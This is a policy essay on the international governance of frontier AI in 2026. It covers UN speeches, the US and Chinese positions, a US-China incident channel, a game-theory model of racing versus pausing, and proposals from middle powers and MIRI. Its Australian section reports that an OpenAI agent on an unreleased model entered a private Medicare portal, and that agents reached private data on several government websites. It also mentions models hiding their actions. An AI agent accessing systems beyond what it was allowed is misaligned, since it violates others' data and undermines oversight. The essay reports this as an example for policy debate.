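Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who presided over the General Assembly's debate, said that 128 delegations had spoken about AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. According to The Straits Times, he added that many had asked who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. These questions cover lost jobs and fraud as well as extinction, so the 128 speeches do not show that 128 governments want a limit on catastrophic risk. None of the demands in the table includes a figure for acceptable risk.

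*The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, an opinion article by Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah in the Mail & Guardian, goes further than most of the speeches. Ohemeng-Boamah wants countries without frontier laboratories to have a formal voice, and he wants someone to test in advance whether operators can suspend a dangerous system or cut off its access.

### The American and Chinese positions

Donald Trump told the General Assembly that people who had exaggerated global warming were now exaggerating the danger from AI, which his government calls superintelligence, or SI. He said that whoever wins in AI "wins", and that the United States would encourage its development while watching for risks.

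In November Trump described the technology as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed care. He opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as accepting reasonable rules that do not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

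His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If he is right, a limit that slowed American companies more than Chinese ones could leave the United States, and perhaps its allies, less safe. That is a good reason to include China in any agreement, but a weaker reason to exclude Kenya, which could help set a limit that bound both powers equally.

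China has been more open to giving other states a role. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stated that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and called for developing countries to have more voice. In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The policy serves China's interests as well as those of poorer countries, because an equal right to develop AI would help China object to American restrictions on chips.

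Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He was describing cooperation between two governments. A larger voice in general AI policy would not by itself give developing countries any control over Chinese laboratories.

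### An email to a public address

An incident in Australia in 2026 showed how little a government may know about a foreign company's models. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) running on an unreleased model was looking up public medical spending when it got into a private statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

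OpenAI learned of the breach in August. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the breach. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

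Altman declined to appear before the Australian parliament's inquiry on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had since begun to monitor its training in real time and had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

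Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data, some of it private, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia.

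Australia had been able to measure French fallout itself, but in 2026 it depended on the foreign company to point out evidence that was in an Australian government system. This was a minor breach that the company believed it understood. A government might be even less likely to notice a model that had learned to hide its actions.

The email also fell far short of the procedure in the International Law Commission's articles, under which a state sends its neighbours an assessment before a hazardous activity begins. A company sent the email to an agency after the damage was done. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they had been free to decide whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

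On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the country would create an AI regulator. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the regulator will check security during development, carry out its own evaluations and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

If parliament passes the law, Australia will gain a claim to information through its own legislation. It can probably enforce the law against companies that want Australian customers, data centres or staff. A small country that few AI companies need may find enforcement much harder. Barring OpenAI from the Australian market would also not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released the model anywhere.

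### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have begun arranging to give each other the kind of warning that Australia lacked. After Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

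The governments still had to decide which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report to it. He thought one likely reason for a report would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Under that rule, the US would warn Beijing if an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital, but not if it broke into an Australian one.

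According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two governments did not put this in a written statement. Bessent said the agreement would not affect their competition, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both governments keep to the agreement, people everywhere would be safer from a war started by AI.

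The terms announced at these meetings give third states no seat, vote or right to a warning, and they include no risk limit in which a third state could claim a say. The dialogue is still worth having for the exposed populations, since the 1963 test ban also began as a bargain between rivals. But Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two powers allow.

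### When two rivals would choose to pause

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show why the two powers might keep racing even if both would prefer to stop. Suppose each government can race or pause. These payoffs are invented:

- If both pause, each gets 40.
- If one races alone and avoids catastrophe, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing.
- If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning the 100, worth 50 on average.
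- In a catastrophe, each loses 500.

What each government should do then depends on the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races | If both race | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Race | Race |
| 15% | 20% | Pause | Race |
| 15% | 30% | Pause | Pause |

In the first row, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, compared with 40 if both pause. If the rival races, racing too is worth −5 on average, while staying out is worth −25. So both race, and each ends up 45 points worse off than if both had paused. A promise to pause would not hold, because each government would gain by breaking it.

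With the risks in the second row, each government would pause if it were sure the other had paused. Inspectors might be enough to stop the race, since neither side would want to cheat. In the last row, a second racer adds so much danger that each government should pause whatever its rival does.

The governments may also disagree about which row applies. Trump's remarks suggest he would put the risk below even the first row. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help bring about a pause as much as diplomacy could, provided both governments believed it.

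The 500 in this example covers only a government's own losses. On these numbers, a government whose rival had paused would pause too only if racing alone carried a risk above 10%. If it also counted foreign deaths, and these made the loss ten times as large, the threshold would fall to about 1.2%. Counting foreigners' share of the benefits would raise that threshold somewhat. Even so, leaving out the exposed populations makes racing look better than it is for the world as a whole.

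Outsiders could also change the rivals' choice by penalizing any government that raced. In the first row, a penalty of more than 30 would make pausing the best choice for both rivals, but it is unclear whether states without frontier AI could impose one that large.

### A pact of middle powers

In 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed an agreement among middle powers, countries with some economic weight but no leading AI companies. They wanted to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China to cooperate. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would then restrict trade with countries that kept developing superintelligence, and increase the penalties if those countries did not stop.

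A country that restricted trade with the United States by itself would suffer badly and achieve little, so no government wants to go first. The pact's starting threshold addresses this because no country has to act until enough others have joined.

The 20 countries whose leaders signed the September statement have roughly 15% of world GDP at market exchange rates and 6% of world population. With India and Brazil, they would pass both thresholds. But a government gives up almost nothing by signing a statement. Canada, for example, signed it but sends most of its exports to the United States, so a trade war between the two would hurt Canadians badly.

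American exports are about 11% of GDP. If members of the pact bought a fifth of those exports and then stopped, the United States would at first lose sales worth about 2% of GDP, or some $650 billion a year. American companies would find other buyers for some of those exports. The loss would be serious, but a government that expects superintelligence to be worth many trillions of dollars might accept it.

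A few members could do more damage than their size suggests. The Netherlands, which signed the statement, could stop ASML from supplying and repairing chipmaking machines. That would slow the supply of chips over several years, but American companies could keep running the data centres they already have, so it would be a poor response to an immediate danger.

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, has suggested steps that each country could take alone. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked all governments to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Exclusion hurts a company most in a large market such as the European Union, and the same law in Peru would have almost no effect on what a company trains in California.

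### An agreement led by the developer states

In a 2025 draft, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI, instead proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world could pursue it safely. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below most estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They would also track advanced chips, check how owners used them and prohibit research that could help developers get around the limit. People could keep using many existing systems.

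This would avoid the problem of the middle powers' lack of leverage, because the two leading members have most of the world's AI computing power. It would also replace a probability that nobody can measure with an amount of computing that inspectors could check. That amount is only a proxy for the risk, so members would have to lower the limit if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing.

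Smaller states might be safer under MIRI's agreement than under any other proposal here, yet have little influence over it. If the United States and China agreed to raise the limit, Kenya could object but probably not stop them. It would also have little say if they kept the limit so long that Kenyans went without medicines they badly needed.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest this was still true at the end of 2026. But the two proposals could work together if pressure from a middle-power pact gave the developer states a reason to negotiate.

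### Adopting AI instead, and the dangers of coercion

Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, who write on AI policy, think middle powers should concentrate on adopting AI. There is a good case for this. A government can train nurses to use existing models, or improve its electricity supply, without anyone's permission. Its economy would grow, and it would become a customer that AI companies would not want to lose. Trying to stop superintelligence might use up its goodwill in Washington and still fail.

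But adopting AI does little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A Kenyan clinic that uses an American model well is no safer from an engineered virus or an AI system that escapes control. Adoption may also weaken a government's bargaining position. If its hospitals and tax office depended on one foreign supplier, the government could not easily threaten to exclude that supplier, because doing so would disrupt its own services.

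A country can combine policies, as Australia is doing by trying to attract investment from the same companies it plans to regulate. It asks them to report incidents and accept evaluations. That is a much smaller demand than giving up their most advanced systems, so we would learn little from its success about whether a pact could force a halt.

Trying to force a halt could create new dangers. A government expecting sanctions might rush to finish its system before they took effect, or move the work into the secret military projects Bostrom warned about. It might also retaliate. When the United States tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

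The most serious danger is war, since both developer states have nuclear weapons. If a pact halved the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but the confrontation added a one in 2,000 chance of a war that killed as many people, the pact would save nobody on average. Members could reduce this danger by publishing their penalties in advance and promising never to go beyond trade. But they would then be asking a government to give up what it regards as a decisive advantage to avoid a loss it could probably afford.
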